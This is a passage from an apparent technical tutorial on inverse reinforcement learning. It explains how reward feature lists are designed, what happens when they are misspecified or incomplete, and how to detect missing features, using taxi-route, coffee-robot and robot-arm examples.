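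Features should also use only what the demonstrator knew when she acted. Suppose a driver turns into a street without knowing there has been an accident there. If the feature map marks the accident, her turn will count as evidence that she is willing to enter streets with accidents, and the learned penalty for doing so will be too small.

### Units and zero points

A feature's units can affect learning, even though a weight of −0.42 per metre expresses the same preference as −420 per kilometre. The penalty on squared weights is a million times larger for the second number, so regularisation could reduce a preference about distance almost to zero just because the distance is in kilometres. Plain gradient steps would also move the kilometre weight towards its target a million times more slowly.

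The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its typical size before fitting. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) does this, then fits MaxEnt IRL weights with a small penalty on their squares. It also requires every cost weight to be zero or positive, which assumes that no driver likes what the features measure. This constraint would have prevented the false preference for wet floors inferred from ten unlucky trips, but it would also hide a real preference, such as one for the scenic route.

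Dividing a feature by a constant is safe, but subtracting its average often isn't. Suppose the coffee robot's steps average 0.8 metres and the designer subtracts 0.8 from the length of every step. With a weight of −0.42 per metre, each step now earns a bonus of 0.34, so covering the same distance in many tiny steps earns more reward. The designer can avoid this by leaving the zero point unchanged, or by adding a feature that equals 1 on every step, whose weight can cancel the bonus.

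### Combinations and context

The reward is a weighted sum of features, so the effect of one feature can't depend on another unless the designer adds a feature for the combination. For example, suppose a "rush hour" feature is 1 for any trip taken at rush hour. It has the same value for every route the driver could take, so its weight cancels out and doesn't affect the predictions. "Miles of interstate during rush hour" differs between routes, so it lets the model learn that drivers avoid the interstate at that time.

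Products like this quickly increase the number of weights. Copying 22 features for five times of day adds 110, so it makes sense to include a combination only when there is some reason to expect it to matter.

### What to leave out

Hard rules don't need features with weights. If a street is one-way, the designer can remove the option of driving the wrong way. The destination doesn't need a feature either if the demonstrator makes the same trade-offs wherever she is going.

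A feature such as "the route she usually takes" would predict her behaviour very well, but, like the reward log π(a | s), it restates that behaviour without explaining it.

### Twenty-two counts for Pittsburgh

The 2008 taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues illustrates most of these decisions. Its states were over 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh, and its actions were 900,000 transitions between them. Its data came from 25 drivers, who covered 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. The study matched the sparse GPS points to roads with a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles and keeps those that agree with the readings.

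The researchers cut the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too cyclic, then trained on a fifth of the rest, around 1,850 trips, and kept 7,403 for testing. Each trip had its own destination, but the same weights applied to all trips and drivers.

Each segment had one road type, one speed category and one lane category. Each transition was straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. The 22 features of a trip were the miles driven in each category and the number of transitions of each kind. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, which used a slightly different set of turns, describes a trip with 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 miles of major streets and 0.3 miles of local streets. The driver went straight 25 times and made five soft right turns.

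In this model, a left turn always leads to the same segment, so the intermediate values in the likelihood cancel exactly along every route, not just on average. Gleave and Toyer prove that MCE IRL then reduces to MaxEnt IRL, so path entropy and causal entropy give the same weights. Real traffic is less predictable, but the model treats a street's delays as part of its fixed cost.

The path formula can also favor routes that drive in circles. If every junction offers two ways on, the number of possible routes doubles with each extra segment. Each segment's reward must then be below −log 2, or about −0.69, or endless routes will take all the probability. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, prove the general condition and report unstable training when rewards came close to zero. The Pittsburgh researchers limited the problem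 by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

The table gives the results on the withheld trips.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

MaxEnt IRL beat the fastest-route model by 6.41 points, and its best rival beat the same model by 5.36. That rival also learned road costs from the drivers, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning these costs, and a smaller part from the maximum entropy method.

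The two differ more in the probabilities they assign. The action-based model divides probability at each junction according to the best route beyond it. If there are three equally good routes and two share their first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while MaxEnt IRL gives each a third. The average log-probability of the drivers' actual trips was −6.85 under MaxEnt IRL and −7.91 under the action-based model, so MaxEnt IRL gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability.

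To make the weights readable, the researchers converted them into seconds by assuming that interstate traffic moves at 65 miles per hour. A mile of interstate then counts as about 55 seconds, and every turn and other kind of road has a value on the same scale. The model also learned a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each segment, which counts against routes made of many short roads. For example, having 60 more segments than another route adds 84 seconds, about as much as a mile and a half of interstate.

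These seconds measure trade-offs, not elapsed time. If a left turn is weighted at ten seconds, drivers will accept about ten more seconds on the interstate to avoid it, whether they dislike the wait, the danger or the effort.

### Adding the time of day

The 22 counts did not depend on the time of day, so the model scored a street the same at 3 a.m. as at 5 p.m. Ziebart and colleagues listed fixing this as future work, giving the example of a driver who avoids a road only at rush hour or a steep road only in winter. The model also used one list of weights for everyone, so it could not represent differences between drivers.

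*Navigate Like a Cabbie* has some evidence that context matters. In its survey, 21 students who drove regularly in the city gave their preferred route for a familiar trip under six conditions, including rush hour and fresh snow. Fifteen changed their preferred route at least once. No route was preferred by more than eight students under any one condition.

The same paper presents PROCAB, an extension of the taxi model. Ziebart and colleagues made separate copies of the road features for five times of day and for weekdays and weekends. They added flags for accidents, congestion and closures from a traffic service sampled every fifteen minutes. Sporting events got no feature even though drivers had rated them almost as important as time of day, so the availability of data seems to have shaped this list as much as importance did.

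The added context raised the share of correct predictions from 91.0% to 93.2% on 55,725 decisions at junctions, removing about a quarter of the errors. The best model that used only the roads just driven reached 86.2%.

PROCAB also matched 82.6% of route distance, but it's hard to say how much of the gain over 78.79% came from context, because it trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20% and gave each road segment its own extra feature. The test trips don't seem to have been easier, since the fastest-route model scored 72.5% on them, almost the same as before.

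### Why not one weight per street?

A model with only a separate weight for each segment would have no data on a street that no cab had used. Even if every training trip in the 2008 study had crossed a hundred segments, there would have been only 185,000 visits in a network of more than 300,000 segments. With road features, each mile driven on a two-lane local street helps to estimate how drivers value every other two-lane local street. This assumes that drivers see no difference between streets with the same listed features.

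Google Maps has enough data to test both kinds of reward, and Barnes and colleagues did so with 110 million trips and a road network of 200 million states. In nine test cities, MaxEnt IRL predicted 45.2% of car trips exactly with a weighted sum of road features, and 49.2% with a weight for every segment. The extra weights corrected for facts that were wrong or missing in the features. In Nottingham, for instance, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment.

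The correction for a Nottingham gate is useless in any other city, but feature-based rewards can be applied elsewhere, though they are usually less accurate there. Barnes and colleagues trained models in five regions and tested each in the other four. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 cases. The largest drop was 9.1%, for a model trained in Barcelona and tested in Syracuse.

PROCAB's combination of shared features and segment weights is a sensible compromise where data are uneven. The shared features give every street a score, and the segment weights adjust it where many trips don't fit that score. On streets with no trips, the penalty on squared weights keeps the adjustment near zero.

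### The cost of a long list

Adding features that overlap can make the weights ambiguous, even though an irrelevant feature can always get a weight of zero. In the PROCAB example, the road-type miles add up to 5.6, and so do the speed miles and the lane miles, because each group divides up the same trip. The 2008 features have the same structure. If someone adds ten seconds per mile to every road type and subtracts ten from every speed band, the cost of each route stays the same.

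Taxi trips can therefore determine the total cost of a mile of a particular kind of road and the cost differences within a group, such as local street minus highway, but no number of trips can determine the cost of "highway" by itself. A designer can remove the ambiguity by keeping total miles as one feature and dropping one category from each group. The dropped category then serves as the point of comparison for the rest of its group.

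Partial overlap is less obvious. Where outcomes are certain, the curvature of the dual function g is the covariance of the features across the model's routes. For two features whose correlation across those routes is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is

1 / (nσ²(1 − ρ²)),

where n is the number of demonstrations and σ is the feature's own spread. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is about ten times what it would be with no correlation. The designer needs ten times as many trips to measure either weight equally well, even though predictions on similar trips may already be good.

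Suppose the coffee robot's feature list contains both metres and seconds, and the owner always walks one metre per second. Her trips fit a cost of 0.5 per metre, 0.5 per second, or 0.25 per metre plus 0.25 per second equally well. If boxes in a ten-metre corridor halve her speed, walking through it costs 5 under the first, 10 under the second and 7.5 under the third.

Ziebart and colleagues offer a more reassuring result, based on two standard tools. Suppose a feature's total over any trip lies between 0 and R. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average over m independent trips is off by more than ε. Adding up that chance for all K features gives

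P(some average is off by more than ε) ≤ 2K exp(−2mε²/R²).

To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (R² / 2ε²) log(2K/δ).

The requirement grows only with the logarithm of K. With δ at 5%, going from 22 features to 2,200 takes 68% more trips.

This growth is slower than in Abbeel and Ng's bound, where the number of trips grows slightly faster than K itself, but the logarithmic bound limits only the largest single feature error, while theirs limits the combined error of all features. Many small errors can still add up to a large difference in reward, which may be as big as ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A long list of features therefore needs few extra trips if only a few of them have large weights, and the 2008 training algorithm favours such solutions.

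The bound covers only the averages of features on the list, not the weights. The researchers could know the average highway miles perfectly and still be unable to separate the highway weight from the speed weights. The bound also assumes that trips are independent, but the 1,850 training trips came from only 25 drivers, each with their own habits.

A short list of features avoids much of this. It needs less data, and a person can read all of it. But any preference missing from the list will show up as noise or in the weight of a related feature. The fastest-route model, an extreme case that uses only travel time, did worst in the taxi study.

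### A list for payment fraud

People still write feature lists by hand for new problems. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, treats fraudsters as the demonstrators. Its reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers fixed in advance, covering payment amounts, the time between payments, the use of cards and devices, and the outcomes of earlier attempts. The paper does not describe a procedure for choosing these features. On a public dataset without payment outcomes or reliable card and device records, the researchers used 34 features describing amounts, intervals, merchants and locations.

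The most interesting features are products of an earlier outcome and the next action. One equals 1 when the payment system has just rejected a payment as risky and the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device. A plain "switches cards" feature would give the switch the same score whether the previous payment was rejected or successful.

The researchers tested the products by removing them. They used the learned behaviour to generate artificial fraud and added it to the training data of a detector at the payment company Ant International. With the products, the artificial fraud raised the detector's AUC, the chance of ranking a random fraudulent payment above a random legitimate one, by 0.39 percentage points. Without them, it lowered the AUC by 0.26 points. The effect was smaller on three other detectors. This is good evidence that the products help to reproduce fraud, but weaker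 evidence that the weights describe what fraudsters want.

The researchers also used the weights to find a pattern they could check directly. In this pattern, a fraudster whose payments keep failing retries one amount on several cards, then does the same with a lower amount. A simple rule for this pattern matched 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones.

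## What happens when the feature list is wrong

A robot that matches its demonstrator's feature averages earns as much reward as the demonstrator, but only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If it isn't, MCE IRL still returns a weight for every listed feature, with no indication that the weights are wrong.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes three ways the feature list can be wrong for a robot that carries coffee across a table. The list is incomplete if it has no feature for the laptop that the user wants to keep dry. It is over-specified if it includes a feature for a wooden bowl that the user doesn't care about. It is wrongly abstracted if it has a feature for the laptop alone when the user is worried about all electronics, including phones.

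### What each fault does to the weights

The effect of a missing feature depends on whether it varies together with the listed ones. If it doesn't, it looks like noise. Suppose one route to the desk is a metre shorter than another, and the coffee robot's owner has a true weight of −1 per metre. Each morning, something missing from the list raises or lowers the shorter route's appeal by 2, with equal probability. She takes the shorter route on 95% of the mornings when its appeal is raised and 27% of the mornings when it is lowered, which is 61% overall. The method fits that 61% with a weight of −0.45 per metre, less than half of her true dislike of walking.

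In choice models with the same exponential form as maximum causal entropy IRL, omitting a predictor generally shrinks the remaining coefficients, as *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) notes. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) simulated choices between two options that depended partly on a variable hidden from the model. A standard model's estimates of the two main weights were off by 34% and 39% on average, and its estimate of their ratio was off by 21%, so omitting a variable seems to distort ratios less than sizes.

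If the missing feature varies with the listed ones, their weights absorb its effect and can end up with the wrong sign.

An irrelevant feature does little harm unless it varies with a relevant one in the demonstrations. If every detour around the laptop also goes around the bowl, a fit whose weights start at zero splits the penalty equally between the two features. The robot will then avoid bowls on tables with no laptop, and it will penalize passing near a laptop half as much when there is no bowl next to it.

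A feature can be too broad or too narrow. If it is too broad, one weight applies to objects that the person treats differently. Suppose the list has a feature for "near an object", and the owner has a true weight of −2.39 on laptops but doesn't mind bowls. Given two equally long routes, she avoids the object 92% of the time if it is a laptop and 50% of the time if it is a bowl. If the demonstrations contain equal numbers of each, she avoids objects 71% of the time, and the fitted weight is −0.89. That is too weak for laptops and too strong for bowls, and it would change with the proportion of bowls in the demonstrations. If the feature is too narrow, such as "near the laptop", its weight may be correct, but the list has no feature for the phone.

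The 2026 robot paper also gives some evidence of how much harm these faults do. It scored learned rewards in a small grid world from 0, for the worst possible route, to 1, for the best. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, 0.95 when one was irrelevant and 0.59 when one was defined too narrowly. The harm from an irrelevant feature depends a lot on the situation, though, since the same method also scored 0.59 in a scenario that needed one addition and one removal.

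### Why a perfect match is not enough

Missing features do the most damage to the theory, because they break the feature-matching guarantee. Write the true reward as

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + c·g(s, a),

where g is a feature that the list omits and c is its weight. Let G(π) be the expected discounted total of g under policy π, and let Gᴰ be the demonstrator's total. The gap between the demonstrator's return and the robot's is then

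Vᴰ − V(π) = θ·(μᴰ − μ(π)) + c(Gᴰ − G(π)).

If the robot matches the listed features exactly, the first term is zero. This leaves

Vᴰ − V(π) = c(Gᴰ − G(π)).

MCE IRL never calculates G, so it does nothing to keep this difference small. It can be as large as the environment allows for a policy that matches the demonstrator's averages on the listed features.

### A robot that learns to like long walks

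In one room, the owner can take two routes. Route A has length 1 and passes her laptop. Route B has length 2, crosses carpet, and avoids the laptop. She takes B on 80% of her trips because she doesn't want to spill coffee on the laptop. Her true weights are −1 for length, −2.39 for passing the laptop, and 0 for carpet. The designer's feature list includes length and carpet but not the laptop.

The learned reward for B has to exceed the reward for A by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to reproduce the owner's choices. B is one unit longer than A and has carpet where A has none, so the two features explain the choices equally well. Starting from zero, the algorithm gives each feature a weight of 0.69. These weights fit the choices perfectly, and they imply that the owner likes carpet and enjoys a longer walk.

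The robot then moves to a new room with two routes. Route C has length 1, crosses bare floor, and does not pass the laptop. Route D has length 3, crosses carpet, and passes the laptop.

| Route | Length | Carpet | Laptop | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Yes | −3.39 | 0.69 |
| B | 2 | Yes | No | −2.00 | 2.08 |
| C | 1 | No | No | −1.00 | 0.69 |
| D | 3 | Yes | Yes | −5.39 | 2.77 |

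Using the learned reward, the robot picks D 89% of the time, whereas the owner would pick it about 1% of the time. Scored by her standards, the robot averages −4.90 per trip, while she would average −1.05.

A designer might notice the positive weight on length and forbid it. That wouldn't help much, because the whole 1.39 would then go to carpet and the robot would still choose D on 80% of trips. Deleting the irrelevant carpet feature would make things worse, because the whole 1.39 would go to length and the robot would choose D on 94% of trips.

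Even if the designer had listed exactly the right features, length and laptop, the robot would still pick D 67% of the time. Fitted from zero on the same trips, the weights would be 0.69 for length and −0.69 for the laptop. The missing feature is only part of the problem, because one pair of routes fixes only one combination of weights, as in the wet-floor example.

More demonstrations reveal the difference between the lists. Suppose the owner also demonstrates in the second room, where she nearly always takes C. With the right list, demonstrations from both rooms are varied enough to determine the weights, which are exactly −1 for length and −2.39 for the laptop. The wrong list again fits both rooms perfectly, but its weights are now about −5.8 for length and +7.2 for carpet. These weights will fail in a third room with two carpeted routes of equal length, one of them past the laptop. The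 owner would avoid the laptop 92% of the time there, but any weights on length and carpet predict an even split, so more varied demonstrations can't make up for the missing laptop feature.

The failure can also occur without moving to a new room. Suppose the first room has a third route, which has length 2 and carpet, like B, but passes the laptop. With her true weights, the owner takes A on 19% of trips, B on 75% and the new route on 7%. B and the new route have the same listed features, so MCE IRL gives each of them 41%. The robot's averages for length and carpet match hers exactly, but it passes the laptop on 59% of trips and she does so on 25%. The return gap is 2.39 × 0.34, or 0.81 per trip, which is nearly as bad for her as making every trip one unit longer.

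### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) proposed a measure of how much of the true reward the learner can't see. The true reward is w*·φ, where φ now contains every relevant feature and w* has length 1. The learner sees only Aφ, where the matrix A is its "worldview". In the simplest case, A deletes some features.

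The kernel of A is the set of all vectors v with Av = 0. These are the changes in the true features that make no difference to what the learner sees. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w*) = max of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The teaching risk equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel. It ranges from 0, when the learner can see everything the reward depends on, to 1, when it can see nothing relevant. In the laptop example, the true weights (−1, 0, −2.39) become (−0.39, 0, −0.92) when scaled to length 1. The laptop is the only feature the learner can't see, so the teaching risk is 0.92.

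If the learner matches every average it can see, the remaining difference μᴰ − μ(π) lies entirely in the kernel. It follows that

|Vᴰ − V(π)| ≤ ρ × ‖μᴰ − μ(π)‖.

When the match is only good to within ε, Haug and colleagues' theorem gives

|Vᴰ − V(π)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ × diam μ(Π).

σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector perpendicular to its kernel. The diameter diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. Improving the match shrinks the ε term but not the second term.

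The first bound can be exact. In the room with three routes, the bound is 0.92 × 0.34 = 0.31, and the loss of 0.81 per trip is also 0.31 once the weights are scaled to length 1.

One of their examples is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling), where the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy walks to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. A policy that does the same at the left-hand end visits the middle cell just as often, so a learner that matches feature averages could end up with either. MCE IRL picks the most random matching policy, which treats left and right alike, so its average reward would be zero. A teacher who wants to limit the worst outcome should demonstrate a policy that is worse than the best one, walking to the middle and then alternating between the middle cell and the one to its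 right. The learner's worst matching policy then stays near the middle instead of at the left-hand end.

Haug and colleagues tested teaching risk in a 20 by 20 grid world with 100 true features and random weights. They gave learners between 1 and 100 random combinations of those features, with five random worldviews for each number. Each learner used Abbeel and Ng's method to try to match the feature averages of an optimal policy. As the teaching risk fell, performance varied less. But many learners did well even at fairly high risk, particularly with little discounting, because a learner can then do well by eventually finding some good region, even if it can't recognise the nearest one. Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative in general.

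I think of teaching risk mainly as a way to understand the problem.

Calculating the risk requires the true weights w*, and a designer who knew them would not need IRL. The risk also depends on the units. If the owner's lengths were in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on length would be a hundred times smaller, and the risk would rise from 0.92 to almost 1 even though the robot's behaviour would not change.

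### When noise is really a hidden feature

An incomplete list can also make a good demonstrator look careless. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time, even though they never make a mistake.

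Rust's model from economics generalises this idea and gives a random-utility reading of MCE IRL. In it, every choice is the best one given rewards that only the demonstrator sees. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) applied the model to drivers in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, where 272 roadside sensors recorded passing cars, in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that drivers don't choose their routes by chance, and prove that MaxEnt IRL is a special case of their model.

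*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the match with soft value iteration from two properties of the Gumbel distribution. If the part of each option's value that the observer cannot see is an independent standard Gumbel draw, each option is best with probability proportional to the exponential of the part the observer can calculate, and the average value of the best option is the log-sum-exp of the calculable parts plus a constant.

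The hidden part of the reward can account for features the designer forgot, but only under strong assumptions, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out. The hidden part has to add to the listed reward, follow the Gumbel distribution, and be drawn anew at each step, independently of earlier draws given the observed state.

A colleague who happens to block one corridor or another might roughly count as noise. The laptop doesn't, because it sits beside route A on every trip and so gives B a constant advantage. The model can't treat that advantage as noise, so the fit attributes it to length and carpet.

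Hidden features that several options share cause a different problem. Suppose the laptop is out on some days and put away on others, and whenever it is out, it lies beside the same two of three routes. When it is put away, the owner likes both of those routes, so if one is closed she will mostly switch to the other. A model that assumes the routes' hidden features are independent instead predicts that her trips will spread over the remaining routes in proportion to their usual shares. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* describes this kind of error as a distortion in the pattern of choices, which is more serious than extra noise.

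Even where the assumptions hold, they justify predicting the doctors' choices but not having a robot copy them. A machine that copied the doctors' frequencies would give treatment B to a random 75% of patients. It would choose correctly for 62.5% of all patients (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while the doctors choose correctly every time. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a similar case in which a driver reacts to the car in front slowing down, which the learner can't see. The IRL policy gets half the driver's reward. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that popular imitation methods, including IRL, assume the learner observes everything the expert used to decide.

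The random-utility reading is therefore a good reason not to call every unexplained choice a mistake. It is a poor reason to stop looking for missing features. (A wrong model of the demonstrator can produce similar errors even when the list is complete.)

### When a poor list still predicts well

A more modest defence is that the list only has to work where the robot will be used. This is sometimes right, and the algebra gives the condition. If the missing feature is a weighted sum of the listed ones plus a constant, g = b·φ + k, on every route available, then

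θ·φ + c·g = (θ + c·b)·φ + ck.

The constant doesn't affect a choice between whole routes, so the weights θ + c·b predict the owner's choices perfectly. In the first room, the laptop feature equals 2 minus the length, so her true reward can be rewritten as 1.39 per unit of length, minus a constant. This rewritten reward perfectly predicts her choices between A and B, but that doesn't mean she likes walking. The relationship between the features fails in the new room, where the shorter route is the one without the laptop.

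The available options have to stay the same too. If the first room gained a carpeted route of length 5 that avoided the laptop, the original learned weights would make the robot take it eight times as often as B, while the owner would take it about a twentieth as often as B. This is especially dangerous with a robot that searches for the highest reward, because it will look for options like this one.

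Benac and colleagues tested standard IRL on data with missing information. In three simulated navigation tasks, the learner saw only positions, while the expert also knew which way to turn at certain points. Standard IRL predicted almost every action correctly elsewhere, but at those points its accuracy was 67.9% in the task with one decision and about 59.5% in the two tasks with two decisions. An overall accuracy score could easily hide these errors. If one step in twenty needed the hidden information, a learner with 67.9% accuracy on those steps and perfect accuracy elsewhere would score 98.4% overall.

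They also hid features in a simulator of cancer treatment, where the expert decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. Accuracy was 93.7% with all but one of the features, 91.7% with three and 87.9% when the learner knew only the month. On real intensive-care records, hiding everything except the time lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 54.8%. The results probably differ because treatment was more regular in the simulator, where the patients were much alike and mostly followed the same schedule.

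Benac and colleagues used neural networks for the reward, so the errors didn't come from restricting it to a weighted sum. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that the chosen features limit which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them, though a restricted function adds further limits. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) considers a case where the true reward contains products of two state variables but the learner has only the square of each variable. It concludes that in continuous environments the recovered reward is only as good as the chosen features.

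The model that used only the month was right 87.9% of the time, which might be enough for a hospital forecasting demand for chemotherapy. But the model has no information about the tumour, so its reward can't explain why the expert gives the treatment, and it would make the same recommendation for a patient whose tumour had already gone.

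## Detecting missing and poorly demonstrated features

In MCE IRL, a missing feature doesn't show up when a designer checks the learned reward by comparing the model's overall feature expectations with the demonstrator's. The algorithm adjusts the weights until these expectations match, whether or not the feature list is complete. To find an omission, the designer has to check something the algorithm did not fit.

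### Splitting the demonstrations by context

In the laptop example, the coffee robot's owner takes the longer, carpeted route B on 80% of her trips to keep her coffee away from the laptop on route A. The feature list contains only length and carpet. Suppose she makes as many trips in another room with the same two routes but no laptop. She has no reason to avoid A there, so she takes B only 27% of the time.

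The routes have the same listed features in both rooms, so any set of weights gives the same prediction for both. When the designer fits all the trips together, the model predicts her average.

| Trips | Owner takes B | Model predicts B | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with the laptop | 80% | 53% | −27 |
| Room without it | 27% | 53% | +27 |
| Both together | 53% | 53% | 0 |

Over all the trips, the model exactly matches the owner's average length of 1.53 and crosses carpet as often as she does, on 53% of trips. The pooled weights are about 0.07 each, and the model's average loss is 0.691 per trip, compared with 0.693 for tossing a coin. The owner has a clear preference in each room, but someone who looked only at the pooled fit would conclude that she hardly cares which route she takes.

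Carelessness can't explain these errors. If she had been less careful in the room without the laptop, her choices would have moved towards 50% but not past it. But her preference reversed, so something other than length, carpet and noise must differ between the rooms. The difference might be the laptop or the person who carried the coffee.

The check doesn't need much data when the effect is this large. With twenty trips in each room, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. Smaller effects need more trips. A designer who tries twenty splits at the usual 5% threshold should also expect about one false alarm.

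The designer can also use the errors to fix the features. Suppose the designer adds a feature for "carpet in the laptop room", with a starting weight of zero. Its gradient is the 27-point mismatch multiplied by that room's share of the trips, so the algorithm would start raising the weight. The new feature would correct the predictions in both rooms, but it would be useless in a third. To predict behavior there, somebody has to work out what differs between the rooms.

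The check's weakness is that the designer has to choose the split. Splitting these trips by weekday would show no difference if the laptop room was used equally often every day. If every recorded trip took place in the room with the laptop, the designer couldn't split them by room. It makes sense to try splitting by anything in the recordings that the feature map leaves out, such as the room, the time of day, the person and the objects in view.

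### How rational the demonstrator looks

A different approach measures how well any weights on the current list can explain the behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used the noisily rational model with an explicit number β for how rational the person appears:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(β θ·f),

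where f holds the path's feature totals. With β at zero, every path is equally likely, and with a very large β the person almost always takes the best one. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate it together with θ, and treat a low β for every possible θ as a sign that the features cannot explain the behaviour.

Doubling θ and halving β changes nothing, so they restrict θ to length 1. β is then the length of the weight vector that an ordinary fit would return, so anyone who has run MaxEnt IRL already has an estimate of it. For the pooled trips in the two rooms, β is about 0.10. With trip length and the laptop on the feature list, it would be 2.59.

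Their implementation keeps a table of probabilities for 19 directions of θ and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Each demonstration updates the table by Bayes' rule, using 1,500 sampled paths to approximate the sum over all possible paths. The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. The absolute size of β has no universal meaning, so they suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

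They tested this with twelve people, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants were asked to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability spread over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

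Two further tests went less well. In one, the participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths happened to stay clear of the laptop. From such a path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. The same thing happens in the coffee example if the owner demonstrates only in the room with the laptop. Length and carpet then explain her choices perfectly and β is 0.98, so nothing suggests that a feature is missing.

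The other test came closer to a false alarm. Participants were asked to keep the cup near the table, and the feature list included the cup's distance from the table, summed along the path. The best path by that measure drops straight to the tabletop and slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the relevant feature was on the list. One demonstration did not identify the feature clearly, but all twelve together did.

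### Corrections that push in an odd direction

People also correct robots by pushing them while they move. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) first developed the idea for these corrections. Suppose a robot carrying a cup has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Someone pushes the arm away from her body, which also lowers it a little. A standard method would infer that she wants the cup closer to the table. But if she had wanted that, she could have pushed straight down with much less effort.

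The robot therefore calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If ‖u‖² is 10 and the easiest equivalent push has a squared norm of 9, β̂ is 3.5. If the easiest equivalent push has a squared norm of 1, β̂ falls to 0.39, because most of her effort went into something the listed features don't measure.

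In recordings of single pushes by twelve people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's feature list included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). The researchers used these recordings to convert β̂ into a probability that a push was relevant to the list. The robot then scales its weight update by that probability, so a push that is probably irrelevant barely changes the weights.

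A live study with twelve participants compared this method with one that learns fully from every push. The researchers measured regret, the gap in feature values between the path the robot took and the path the participant was supposed to teach. Regret was significantly lower with the new method when the corrected feature was missing from the list (p = 0.001), but did not differ significantly when the feature was on the list. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it what the participant wants.

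### A missing feature or a clumsy person?

A low β may occur because the person cares about something that isn't on the list, or because they are bad at moving a robot arm. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a wrong feature list from a wrong model of the person. They also consider it a fundamental problem that a rich enough set of rewards will nearly always contain one that explains a single demonstration, so that a missing feature looks like slight noise. To address this, they suggest collecting more demonstrations from more varied situations.

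Varied situations help because a missing feature causes errors that depend on the situation. In the coffee example, β is 0.10 when the two rooms are fitted together, but 0.98 in the room with the laptop and 0.71 in the other when they are fitted separately. An owner who chose her routes at random would look random in each room. A designer who finds a low β should therefore refit the model within each context before blaming the demonstrator. (Separate fits have more weights to adjust, so β will rise a little anyway when there are few trips.)

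Benac and colleagues' algorithm estimates how much of what the decision-maker knew may be missing from the recorded data. This is useful in medicine, where nobody can ask the doctors to treat the same patients again.

How a robot should respond to a low β depends on its job. It can stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input, or act on its prior belief. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the robot ask the person to teach it a new feature when β is low.

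### Features the demonstrations neglect

A feature can be on the list and still get the wrong weight. Suppose the designer has listed the distance to the laptop and the owner cares about it, but during the demonstrations she concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The feature is underspecified rather than missing, so the designer needs to collect better evidence about it instead of extending the list.

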